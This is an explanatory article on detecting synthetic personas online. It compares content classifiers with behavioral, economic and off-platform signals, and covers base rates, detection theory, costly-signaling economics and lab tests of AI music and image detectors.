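# Behavioral Footprints and Content Classifiers in Detecting Synthetic Personas Online

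## What a synthetic persona is and how one can be detected

A synthetic persona is an account or profile that presents an invented person or group as real. Its operator may run one persona or several thousand. Synthetic personas appear wherever people can publish under a name they choose and profit from it, including music streaming, stock imagery, customer reviews and social media. The practice is older than generative AI, and some well-known personas never published machine-generated content.

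In music, where operators of synthetic personas earn royalties, the best-known example is The Velvet Sundown. The band appeared on Spotify in June 2025 with two albums of folk-country and a biography that named its members, including a singer called Gabe Farrow and a guitarist called Lennie West. It soon had a million monthly listeners, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). On 3 July its operators admitted to running a "synthetic music project" that used AI for the band's compositions, vocals and images.

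Operators of synthetic personas in stock imagery earn licence fees. Eduardo Martins was supposedly a Brazilian war photographer who volunteered for the United Nations, and he had over 120,000 followers on Instagram. PetaPixel's *Fake War Photographer Gets Exposed After Fooling the World* (2017) reports that a BBC journalist could not find anyone who had met him. At least some of his pictures belonged to an American photographer, Daniel C. Britt, and Getty Images was selling one of them under Martins's name for $575.

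Reviews bring in ratings, which bring in sales. In the ordinary case, a seller pays for five-star reviews from people who never bought the product. Shops can also invent experts. B&H Photo, a large American camera retailer, ran a guide on its blog under the name of Alexandra Ibarra, described as a photographer, snowboarder and chef. PetaPixel's *B&H Photo Published an AI-Generated Guide Written by a Fake Person* (2023) traced her portrait to an AI-generated picture on Adobe Stock.

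Operators of synthetic personas on social media usually want influence. The founders of Chaotic Good Projects, a digital marketing agency, said in March 2026 that they created fake fan accounts to post, comment and share videos of the musicians they promote, according to NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026). The goal is for real listeners and recommendation algorithms to treat this activity as a sign of popularity.

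### Synthetic content and synthetic personas

Whether a machine made the content and whether the person exists are separate questions, though people often confuse them when they argue about such cases. Kid Rock is a real person who used Suno, an AI music generator, for choir and orchestral passages on an album, and he defended this as using another tool, according to International Business Times UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026). Martins did not exist, but a person took the photographs he sold. Together, the two questions give four possible cases.

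| | Human-made work | AI-made work |
|---|---|---|
| **Real person** | Most musicians, photographers and customers. There is nothing to detect, and any flag is a mistake. | Kid Rock; a photographer who sells AI images under his own name. A content classifier can flag the work. The behavioral footprint is that of a real person. |
| **Invented person** | Martins; paid reviewers writing as made-up customers; "ghost artists", meaning musicians whose recordings a company releases under invented names. A content classifier finds nothing. Only the behavioral footprint can give the persona away. | The Velvet Sundown; Alexandra Ibarra. Either approach can work. |

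A content classifier judges from a text, image or recording alone whether a machine made it, so it separates the columns of this table. The behavioral footprint, everything an account leaves behind apart from its content, separates the rows. A platform that uses a content classifier to remove invented people will therefore wrongly remove some of the real people in the upper right, whose work is AI-made, and miss all the invented people in the lower left, whose work is not. How much this matters depends on how often AI-made work and invented people occur together. If nearly all the AI music on a service came from invented bands, the classifier would be a fairly good test of whether a band exists. It is a poor test of whether a contributor exists at Adobe Stock, where Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines* allow contributors to sell AI images if they label them. Spotify treats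 whether an artist exists and whether the music is AI-made as separate questions. Its *AI Persona Badging* acknowledges that an artist with the badge may have music made entirely by humans.

Checking a behavioral footprint has the opposite weakness, because confirming who somebody is cannot catch a real supplier of fake pictures. Early in 2026, AI-generated pictures of the war in Iran reached Der Spiegel, the Dutch broadcaster RTL and the German broadcaster DW, all through respectable photo agencies. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, trace them to SalamPix, an Iranian agency that was already a known supplier. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* explains that the Dutch agency ANP handles around 60,000 images a day, far too many to examine one by one, so agencies vet a source once and then accept what it sends.

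Some cases do not fit the table. *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (Wilkins, 2026) describes spam operations that put AI-made tunes on the profiles of real jazz artists. This is impersonation, since the musician is real and the profile is old but somebody else is publishing. It calls for a different test, which is to check whether the account's behavior has suddenly changed. Pseudonyms are easier to classify. A novelist with a pen name is a real person who did the work, and nobody would call her a synthetic persona unless she also invented a life to go with the name and asked readers to believe in it.

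### What a content classifier needs

There are two main types of content classifier, and *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) compares them on social media posts. Training-free classifiers look for statistical patterns that machine text tends to have. One of them, Binoculars, scores each text with a pair of language models. Trained classifiers learn the difference from many examples labelled as human or machine. Both types give each item a score, and whoever runs the classifier sets the threshold for flagging it.

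All of this requires only the item itself, so anybody who can read a post, download a picture or play a song can test it without the platform's help. Trokhymovych and colleagues published one of their trained models, and they note that platforms have made it harder to obtain data about accounts, which leaves outside researchers with little besides content. But content is also what an operator controls most completely. Any change an operator makes to avoid detection is an adaptation, and rewording a post with a better language model is about the easiest one.

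### The three parts of the behavioral footprint

**Account behavior** covers an account's age, the timing and volume of its activity, its followers, and whom or what it interacts with. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, built a detector for automated Twitter accounts from 24 such measurements, including posts per day and the ratio of accounts followed to followers. The bots in his data were on average nearly three years younger than the human accounts. He argues for relying on these measurements because an operator cannot edit the platform's record of when an account opened, what it posted, or how many other users added it to their lists.

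That argument holds for only some of the 24. Thirteen of them describe the handle, the display name and how fully the owner has filled in the profile, and an operator can set all of these in a few minutes except the verified badge. Account age is harder to fake, but an operator can buy an old account, and Katyal acknowledges that his detector does not solve this problem. Anyone can look up the public part of an account's behavior, such as follower counts and posting times, but only the platform has the rest, including deleted posts and login records.

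Some behavior is suspicious mainly when many accounts share it. A coordination signal is a similarity between accounts that is too close to be chance, such as shared timing, links or customers. Renée DiResta, then a researcher at Stanford, became suspicious of a sales message on LinkedIn when a second profile sent her an identical one with the same emojis (Michigan Public, 2022). Ariyarathne, Flammini and Menczer (2026) studied a subtler signal in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*. They measured how much accounts change their habits from one period to the next, and found that accounts in the same campaign change theirs in very similar ways. Such comparisons need data on many accounts, which again gives the platform an advantage.

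**Economic signals** are the purchases, sales, plays, royalties and payouts connected to an account. The platform holds most of these records, and the payment processor holds records of where the money ends up. A hundred personas may look unrelated on the site, but payment records link them if their earnings go to one bank account. Ticketmaster had this inside view when, in April 2026, it cancelled thousands of Harry Styles tickets that it said scalpers had bought through accounts with fake identities. Outsiders have to estimate from public figures. Kapwing, a company with an AI editing product, used streaming and follower figures to estimate that the ten most popular AI artists had earned $6.1 million, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*. Nobody outside the platforms can check that estimate against actual payouts.

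**Off-platform corroboration** is evidence outside the platform that the person exists, such as concerts, a registered business, identity documents, or people who have met them. Anyone can check most of this evidence, except identity documents, which the account holder shows only to a verifier. DiResta and her colleague Josh Goldstein found more than a thousand LinkedIn profiles that appeared to have computer-generated faces, and they found no evidence of the people elsewhere online. According to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*, listeners on Reddit became suspicious of the band for the same reason.

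A lack of concerts or press coverage is weak evidence on its own that a persona is synthetic, because a teenager who has just uploaded a first song has none either. Press coverage can also mislead. Martins sent editors newspaper pages, some of them faked, that supposedly showed his published work, and each new publication made the next editor less inclined to check. Corroboration is useful only when it comes from a source the persona did not supply.

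### How often a flag is right

Researchers usually summarise a detector with a number called ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic case above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. One of the classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained reached 0.720 on single posts from real Twitter accounts. When they averaged its scores over all of an account's posts, the same classifier reached 0.989, because small hints add up. (The bots in that test had openly revealed themselves, so they were probably easier to catch than most.)

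ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but not how many innocent people a platform will accuse once it has picked a threshold. That number depends on the false positive rate, the share of genuine items or accounts that the detector wrongly flags. Katyal tested his account-history detector and a content-based one on the same 416 genuine accounts. The account-history detector wrongly flagged 14 of them (3.4%), and the content-based detector flagged 54 (13.0%).

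Whether a false positive rate of a few percent is harmless depends on the base rate, the share of all items or accounts that are synthetic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, and two platforms with 10,000 accounts each use it.

| | 2% of accounts are fake | 50% of accounts are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 200 | 5,000 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 180 | 4,500 |
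| Genuine accounts flagged | 98 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 99% |

If a detector flags 90% of fake accounts and 1% of real ones, and b is the share of all accounts that are fake, then the share of flagged accounts that are fake is 0.90b / (0.90b + 0.01(1 − b)). This falls below one half when fewer than about 1.1% of accounts are fake.

The detector is the same in both columns, but the sensible way to use it differs. Where half the accounts are fake, a platform could remove every account the detector flags and correct the occasional mistake on appeal. Where 2% are fake, the same policy would remove roughly one genuine musician, photographer or customer for every two fakes, and those who earn money through their accounts would lose income. In that case, a flag is a reason for someone to look more closely. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models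 for automatic bans, because the models sometimes mistake real people for bots.

Published tests tend to overstate the share of a detector's flags that are right, because their samples contain so many fakes. Bots made up 43% of Katyal's test accounts, and about 95% of his account-history detector's flags were right. If 2% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would be about 35%. For his content-based detector, it would drop from 80% to about 10%.

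Requiring two signals to agree makes flags much more reliable, provided that the signals are wrong about different people. If the 2% platform runs a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, on the 278 flagged accounts, it keeps 162 of the 180 fakes and about one of the 98 genuine accounts. Over 99% of the remaining flags are then correct, but the platform catches 81% of fakes instead of 90%. Full independence is unrealistic in practice, but a content classifier and a check on payouts are unlikely to be wrong about the same people, whereas two content classifiers may well both misclassify people with the same unusual prose style.

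The base rate must also be for synthetic personas, which can differ from the rate for synthetic content. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported that share for May 2025, using a count from the photographer Robert Kneschke. Euronews (2025) reported that Deezer, a French streaming service, put the AI-made share of its uploads at nearly 20% that year. The share of contributors or artists who do not exist could be much lower if a few prolific accounts upload most of the synthetic content, or higher if many invented people sell human work. A content classifier's flag on an Adobe Stock picture is therefore quite likely to be right about the picture, but it is very weak evidence about whether the photographer exists.

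## What theory predicts about signals that operators try to fake

Operators adapt to detection, so a detector's current error rates are a poor guide to its error rates after a year of use. Theory helps predict which signals will stay reliable. Researchers have proved a limit on how well any program can tell machine text from human text, and a separate theory, which began in economics, explains when faking a signal is worthwhile.

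### The limit on detecting machine text

If a language model produced every possible text exactly as often as people do, no detector could do better than guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how well detectors can do when the match is imperfect. Its result depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For any collection of texts, there is some probability that a human-written text belongs to it and some probability that a machine-written text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible collections. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

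The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector catches at most 21% of machine texts. On a platform with 10,000 accounts, 200 of them fake, and one text from each, it would flag at most 42 fakes along with 98 genuine users. Adding up the best possible catch rates over all false positive rates gives the limit:

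ROC-AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 for a TV of 0.2 and 0.875 for a TV of 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means human and machine writing overlap very little.

The theorem is not in dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as language models improve. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues supported the assumption with small networks trained on artificial three-word sequences, and with four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, after collapsing its vocabulary into five groups. In both tests, the larger models came closer to their target.

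Newer evidence, however, suggests that ordinary AI text has not become hard to recognise, despite seven years of better language models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on essays, news, fiction and other documents averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial content classifier, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human-written English texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Since the catch rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV, the TV for those texts must be about 0.97 or more.

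Operators do not have to publish ordinary output, though. The theorem also covers a model trained to imitate a particular person or group, and TV could be much smaller for such a model. Social media posts are also far shorter than 751 words. The classifier of Trokhymovych and colleagues reached 0.720 on single Twitter posts, which implies only that TV for those posts was at least 0.25. The true figure may be higher, since no real detector is perfect, but it need not be.

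### What changes with many posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector rarely has to judge a suspected bot from one text. Their example is a Twitter account, which leaves a long series of posts. Even if human and machine writing differ only slightly in each post, the differences add up, and the TV between whole collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow. More text is useless only if the two kinds of writing are identical. The number of texts a detector needs grows at least in proportion to

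(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

where A is the ROC-AUC it should reach. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts, and raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much averaging helps. Assume that a classifier's scores on human posts and machine posts follow two bell curves of the same width, and that scores within each group are independent from post to post. The ROC-AUC is then Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An ROC-AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a gap of 0.82. Averaging the scores of 20 posts leaves the centres where they are but narrows both curves by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. This increases the gap to 3.7 standard deviations and the ROC-AUC to 0.995.

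When Trokhymovych and colleagues gave their classifier 20 posts per account, they measured about 0.97. That is what the model predicts for about 10 independent posts. Posts from one account share topics, a style and, if a machine wrote them, probably a prompt, so a classifier that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the next. It does not take much dependence to explain the difference. A correlation of 0.05 between the scores of any two posts from the same account is enough:

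| Posts averaged | ROC-AUC if posts are independent | ROC-AUC with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.99 |

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of posts provides no more evidence than 20 independent ones. Some of the difference may have another cause, such as scores that do not follow bell curves. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues accounts for dependence by adding terms that grow with its strength. In their experiment, a simple classifier improved from 0.73 on one text to 0.97 on two texts from the same source. The bell-curve model predicts only about 0.81 for two texts, so something else in the experiment probably helped. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much a second post improves detection.

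Dependence also affects genuine users. Averaging reduces a classifier's random errors but not its consistent ones. If someone's natural prose resembles machine text, a detector that averages over their posts will become more confident in the wrong classification as they write more.

Machine text can also contain passages that no detector could attribute. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found sentences in fully machine-written texts that matched human ones exactly, typically stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter". If a share *a* of the sentences is human-like, the main term in the number of sentences a detector needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*)², so it quadruples when half the sentences are human-like. An operator would get the same effect by mixing human-written posts into an account.

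Averaging also fails when a persona writes very little, such as an invented customer who may post a single review and never return. If an operator pays people to write, the best possible ROC-AUC for a content classifier falls to 0.5. How many operators use either tactic depends on what it costs.

### Signals that cost a fake more than a genuine user

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring, where an employer can see applicants' education but not their ability. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one is worth 2. Acquiring y units of education costs a less able worker y and an able one y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

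Less able workers will not get the required education, y*, if it costs them more than the extra pay, which means y* > 1. Able workers will get it if it costs them less than the extra pay, which means y*/2 < 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but no requirement would if education cost both groups the same.

A platform is in the employer's position. A signal separates genuine users from synthetic personas if faking it costs an operator more than the persona earns, and genuine users find the account worth the effort of showing it. Genuine users often have a large advantage because they produce the evidence without trying. A band that plays concerts, for example, has venue listings and people who saw it play. A signal stops working when AI removes this advantage. A polished biography and a professional portrait used to take some effort,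 but an operator can now generate a thousand of each in less time than a real musician needs to write one biography.

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices such as age, which they cannot. Account age resembles an index, but it is a fixed trait of the account rather than its owner, who may have bought the account.

In Spence's signaling model, each job applicant needs only one education, but an operator may need thousands of personas. It therefore matters whether a cost applies to each post, each account or the whole operation. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 personas and each earns $20 before the platform removes it. Software that costs $2,000 adds $2 per persona and leaves a profit of $18,000. A check that costs $25 per account would cost the operator $25,000, which is more than the personas earn, while a genuine user with one account would pay only $25.

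### Rules that allow for a response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to the design of classifiers. It starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If schools selected pupils by counting the books in their homes, parents would buy books that nobody reads, and the count would stop predicting how well pupils do.

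Faking signals can be modeled as a game with two moves. A designer publishes a rule, and each person, knowing the rule, changes whichever features are worth the effort. The designer succeeds if the rule still classifies people according to what they were before the changes. A good rule gives little weight to features that are easy to change. For the others, it sets a higher threshold than it otherwise would. People who start far below the threshold won't find it worth the effort to reach, while most of those who deserve to pass are already above it or close.

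Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They assigned a cost to each of 15 features, based mainly on the income a spammer would lose by changing it. Writing more words or using fewer capital letters cost almost nothing. Gaining followers was expensive, and so was removing a link or a phone number, because a spam message without contact details brings in no customers. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers changed their features only slightly, and also when the assumed costs were partly wrong. The experiment supports the method, but it doesn't establish what these changes cost real spammers, because the researchers guessed the costs and simulated the responses.

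A platform could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Operators with many accounts are especially well placed to infer a rule, since they see which of their accounts survive.

### What each signal costs to fake

The table below applies this reasoning to the signals in a persona's content and behavioral footprint. Its entries are judgments about how each signal works, not measured prices.

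| Signal | What an operator needs to fake it | The cost falls on | Does AI lower the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, images or sound | A generator and some editing | Each post | Yes, to almost nothing |
| Profile text and portrait | A few minutes | Each account | Yes, to almost nothing |
| Posting times and volume | Scheduling software | The operation | Somewhat; the software was already cheap |
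| Account age | Waiting, or buying an old account | Each account | No, though AI can keep an account active while it ages |
| Followers | Other accounts that follow, or a seller who has them | Each account | Partly; AI can run fake followers but cannot make real people follow |
| No visible coordination | Different texts, schedules and targets for each account | The operation, rising with its size | Partly; AI varies the texts, but the accounts still need a common target |
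| Plays, purchases and sales | Subscriptions or products, paid for by someone | Each play or purchase | No |
| A separate payout destination | A bank account in another name | Each account | Hardly |
| Identity documents | A forged document or a willing person | Each account | Partly; AI can draw a document but cannot enter it in the issuer's records |
| Concerts and acquaintances | Performers, venues and witnesses | Each persona | No |
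| Press coverage | Faked pages, or a journalist who does not check | Each persona | Yes for faked pages, much less for independent coverage |

AI makes it easier to fake any signal that consists of a file or routine work. It helps much less with signals that require money, elapsed time or another person's cooperation, so most economic signals and off-platform corroboration are much harder to fake than content.

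Account behavior falls in between. Katyal says his argument for relying on it does not hold for two kinds of account: "sleeper" accounts, which build up an ordinary history over years before anyone uses them, and stolen accounts, whose history is genuine. Sleepers used to need somebody to keep them active. If AI does that work, the operator mostly just has to wait, which deters someone who needs money this month but not someone patient.

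### Signals a scheme cannot drop

The Apontador spammers could delete a phone number in a second, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the message. Some signals of synthetic personas are similar. An operator can drop a stock phrase, a default profile picture or a regular posting schedule at no loss, but cannot drop whatever makes the scheme pay:

- **Music:** an operator who fakes an audience to earn royalties needs plays, and the royalties need a payout destination.
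- **Stock imagery:** the account needs licence sales and, again, somewhere to send the money.
- **Reviews:** the seller needs high ratings on a particular product.
- **Social media:** an influence campaign needs many accounts to push the same song, candidate or claim.

Operators can disguise these signals, but doing so has drawbacks. An operator who needs a million plays can spread them over a thousand invented artists so that none of them stands out. The total is still a million plays, though, and the artists must either share payout destinations, which links them, or use separate ones, which means setting up a thousand instead of one. An influence campaign can likewise push a message less often from each account, but it then needs more accounts or reaches fewer people.

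Real musicians also have plays and payouts, so evidence that a musician is fake has to come from a pattern, such as accounts that share a payout destination. Even that pattern can be innocent, because a record label collects royalties for many artists.

Some personas also produce normal economic signals. If The Velvet Sundown's million monthly listeners were real people, the band's plays and payouts would look like any other band's. In other cases, the money never passes through the platform. A marketing agency that runs fake fan accounts invoices its clients, and a government that runs fake voter accounts may pay the operators a salary. Coordinated pushing is then the only one of the four signals still available to the platform.

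### Genuine users who cannot afford the signal

Costly signals are also costly for some honest people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve to pass must bear to pass. It starts from the rule that would be most accurate if nobody changed their behavior, and proves that any rule more accurate than this one when people do respond also imposes a higher burden. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the institution's accuracy improves. The proof assumes that looking more genuine always costs more and that everyone responds in the most profitable way. Milli and colleagues doubt the second assumption, but their lending example, in which creditworthy Americans open unneeded credit lines to raise their credit scores, shows that the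 burden is real.

In screening for synthetic personas, the problem is worst for genuine users who earn little. The $25 check described above deters an operator whose personas earn $20 each. A musician who earns $5,000 a year can easily afford it, but it also deters a beginner who earns $10. Because the charge separates accounts by what they earn, it excludes low-earning musicians along with unprofitable fakes. Judging accounts by followers, age or press coverage similarly disadvantages newcomers, who have had no time to acquire them.

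A platform can reduce the burden in several ways, but each also helps operators. It can accept any one of several proofs, so that a musician without concerts can show an identity document instead, but an operator will then choose whichever proof is easiest to fake. It can delay the check until an account has earned a certain sum, which spares beginners, but an operator can then run more personas and keep each one below that sum. Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a rule somewhere between the one that ignores faking and the one that best resists it. Spence's example gives a reason not to make the rule too strict, since a requirement of 1.9 sorts his workers no better than one of 1.1, and the able workers bear all the extra cost.

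### Signals that somebody sells

An operator who needs a signal can produce it or buy it, and will normally choose whichever is cheaper. A three-year-old account takes three years to produce, but a seller can age thousands at once and offer them at a price that has little to do with the wait. Such markets exist, and they leave account age as a deterrent only to operators whose personas each earn less than the price of an account. In the example above, an operator who paid $5 for an aged account would keep $15 of the $20 that each persona earns. Few honest newcomers would think of buying an old account, so a rule based on age would then mostly keep them out instead of the operators.

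Followers, ratings and plays can be bought and sold the same way. Identity documents and payout destinations are harder to sell in bulk because each one requires another person willing to lend a name or a bank account, and that person may reveal the arrangement or face charges.

But buying a signal can create new evidence. A seller who supplies many operators probably uses the same pool of accounts for all of them, so the customers end up with the same followers or reviewers. Stolen accounts have a convincing past, but Katyal notes that their behavior changes abruptly when the new user takes over.

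## Laboratory tests of content classifiers for music, images and text

Researchers test a content classifier on items known to be made by people or by machines and count its mistakes. Classifiers usually do very well on unedited files from a generator whose output they were trained on. They do much worse on edited files and files from other generators, both of which are common on real platforms.

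### Why AI-generated music contains regular peaks

Most music generators first compose a piece as a compressed code, which a component called a decoder then expands into the tens of thousands of numbers per second that make up a sound file. Each layer of the decoder turns every number it receives into several. A layer that turns each number into eight produces its output in blocks of eight, and any unevenness within a block repeats in every block. If the layer receives 1,000 numbers per second, the unevenness repeats 1,000 times per second, which adds a faint tone at 1,000 Hz and others at its multiples.

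In general, a layer that receives f numbers per second and turns each into k leaves ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks in the sound spectrum, spaced f Hz apart starting at zero, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. The layer in the example leaves five peaks, at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. Several layers in a row leave a denser pattern of peaks.

The peaks' positions depend only on the decoder's design. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments at Deezer in which researchers trained the same design on different music collections and from different random starting points. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies every time.

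A classifier can use simple arithmetic to find the peaks that a music generator leaves at fixed frequencies in a recording. It measures the energy at each frequency, averages over the whole recording and subtracts a smooth baseline. Notes and voices largely average out because they change from moment to moment, while the peaks remain. A small statistical model then checks whether these peaks match those of a known generator. The Deezer researchers who proposed this method measured an accuracy above 99%.

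### What editing does to the evidence

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), also from Deezer, trained a neural network to find the traces itself. If the genuine tracks in the training data had been mostly classical and the AI tracks mostly rap, the network could have scored well by recognising rap. To prevent this, the researchers passed each of 25,000 genuine tracks through four types of decoder, in nine settings altogether. The copies had the same music and file quality as the originals, so they differed only in the decoder's traces. The network was 99.8% accurate on snippets of less than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from tracks that Meta's generator MusicGen had composed from text prompts.

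They then tested the same network on audio they had altered in ways an ordinary user might. The table averages their results over the nine decoder settings.

| Change to the audio | AI-made audio caught | Genuine audio correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 96% | 99.7% |
| Stretching in time | 78% | 99.4% |
| Shift in pitch | 34% | 99.4% |
| Heavy compression, depending on the format | 17–49% | 99.3–99.7% |

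The column for genuine audio hardly changes. Afchar and colleagues conclude that the network detects traces it has learned and classifies everything else as genuine. Its flags remained reliable in this test, but a "genuine" result was very unreliable once somebody had altered the file.

Unfamiliar generators caused the same failure. When the network was trained on only one decoder setting, it usually recognised output from other settings of the same type but detected almost no output from other types. Further training on altered files, or on the new decoder, restored its accuracy. Afchar and colleagues point out that there will always be another edit or generator, and they compare maintaining a classifier to maintaining antivirus software.

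### Classifiers built to withstand editing

Dugelay and colleagues designed a classifier to be unaffected by changes in playback speed. Playing a track 10% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.1, so peaks at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz rise by 100, 200 and 300 Hz. On a logarithmic scale, all the peaks move the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape. The classifier slides a learned template along this scale and scores the best match. The position of that match also shows how much the speed changed.

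They tested it and the earlier peak-based method on 5,000 tracks from Suno version 5 and 5,000 genuine tracks. The shares below are calculated from the precision and F1 scores they report.

| Training audio | Test audio | Earlier method catches | New method catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | under 1% | 58% |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 60% | 98% |

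Training the earlier method on altered audio helped, but it then wrongly flagged about 18% of genuine tracks, compared with about 1% for the new method.

The new classifier still struggles with shifts in pitch, catching only about 16% of Suno tracks with altered pitch. Its ROC-AUC on these tracks was 0.963 because they still tended to score above the genuine ones, but most of their scores had dropped below the threshold for a flag. Dugelay and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold or also training on pitch-shifted audio. They did not test other common edits, such as equalisation or compression. The classifier also has to be retrained for each new generator, though this takes less than five minutes on a home graphics card.

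Other classifiers have different weaknesses. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on music from ten generators. Deezer's peak-based method missed 93.6% of AI tracks after changes to pitch or tempo, but only 5.2% after changes to loudness. AST, a neural network that examines the full spectrum over time, missed 4.2% after the pitch and tempo changes and 24.9% after MP3 compression. The best networks also coped much better with unfamiliar generators than Afchar's had, often exceeding 95% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of AI tracks caught and the share of genuine tracks passed) on a generator left out of their training data. Training on the nine other generators probably helped, and Liu and colleagues note that some of the ten had learned from the same music collections, which may make their output similar.

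Editing can also make genuine music look artificial. For *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected AI versions and human edits (including remixes and slowed-down versions) of the same 95 songs from YouTube. They trained a network to distinguish them and tested it on songs it had not encountered. Its balanced accuracy was 0.811 on whole videos, where guessing gives 0.5. On ten-second clips, it correctly flagged 84% of the AI music but also flagged 28% of the edited human music. At these rates, if a tenth of the clips on a service were AI-made, about one in four flags would be correct.

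The test set had fewer than a hundred AI and edited videos from 15 songs. Some of the "human" edits may have involved AI tools, since the labels relied partly on what uploaders wrote. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the high figures from tests that use only clean recordings as the genuine class.

### Images from new generators

Many image generators also end with a decoder, and *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studied how to detect images by the traces it leaves. The method compresses an image and decodes it again. An image that came from that decoder barely changes, because it already has the form the decoder produces, while a photograph changes more. With the exact decoder, the method caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion while wrongly flagging 5% of photographs, but it caught only 7–42% with a nearly identical version of the decoder. The test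 is therefore hard to apply to a commercial generator whose decoder is secret.

Classifiers that learn from examples have a similar problem with new generators. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, tested published detectors on images from seven recent generators. Several of them had scored 91–96% on GenImage, an older benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022. Scores on the new images ranged from 52% to 79%. These averages combine two kinds of mistake, which are easier to understand separately:

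| Detector | Genuine images wrongly flagged | FLUX.1 images caught | Nano Banana 2 images caught | GPT-Image 2 images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | about 1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ForgeLens | under 1% | 0.7% | 0% | 99% |
| LOTA | about 92% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| DINO-Det | about 6% | 87% | 29% | 54% |

UniFD and LOTA have the same average accuracy, just under 50%, but UniFD classified nearly all images as real and LOTA classified nearly all as synthetic. ForgeLens detected almost every image from OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and none from Google's Nano Banana 2, though the samples from both generators were small. An operator's images may therefore pass a detector like ForgeLens today because of the generator used, even if the operator hasn't tried to avoid detection.

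Newer training data help a great deal. Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on images from Qwen-Image, one of the seven generators, and retested them on all seven. A detector called LTD improved from 56% to 93%, and UniFD from 50% to 79%. The gain did not extend to genuine photographs in which AI had replaced or removed an object, where the retrained detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 52–63%. This matters for stock imagery because a synthetic persona can sell lightly altered copies of other people's photographs as well as fully AI-generated images.

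Personas may also need pictures of documents, like the faked newspaper pages that Eduardo Martins sent to editors. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on receipts, web pages, news pages and screenshots made with GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Existing detectors did worse on these images than on older benchmarks. Most look for unnatural textures and colours, but the flaws in a fake document are more likely to be in the edges of letters, the lines of a table or the alignment of a page.

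### Resized and recompressed images

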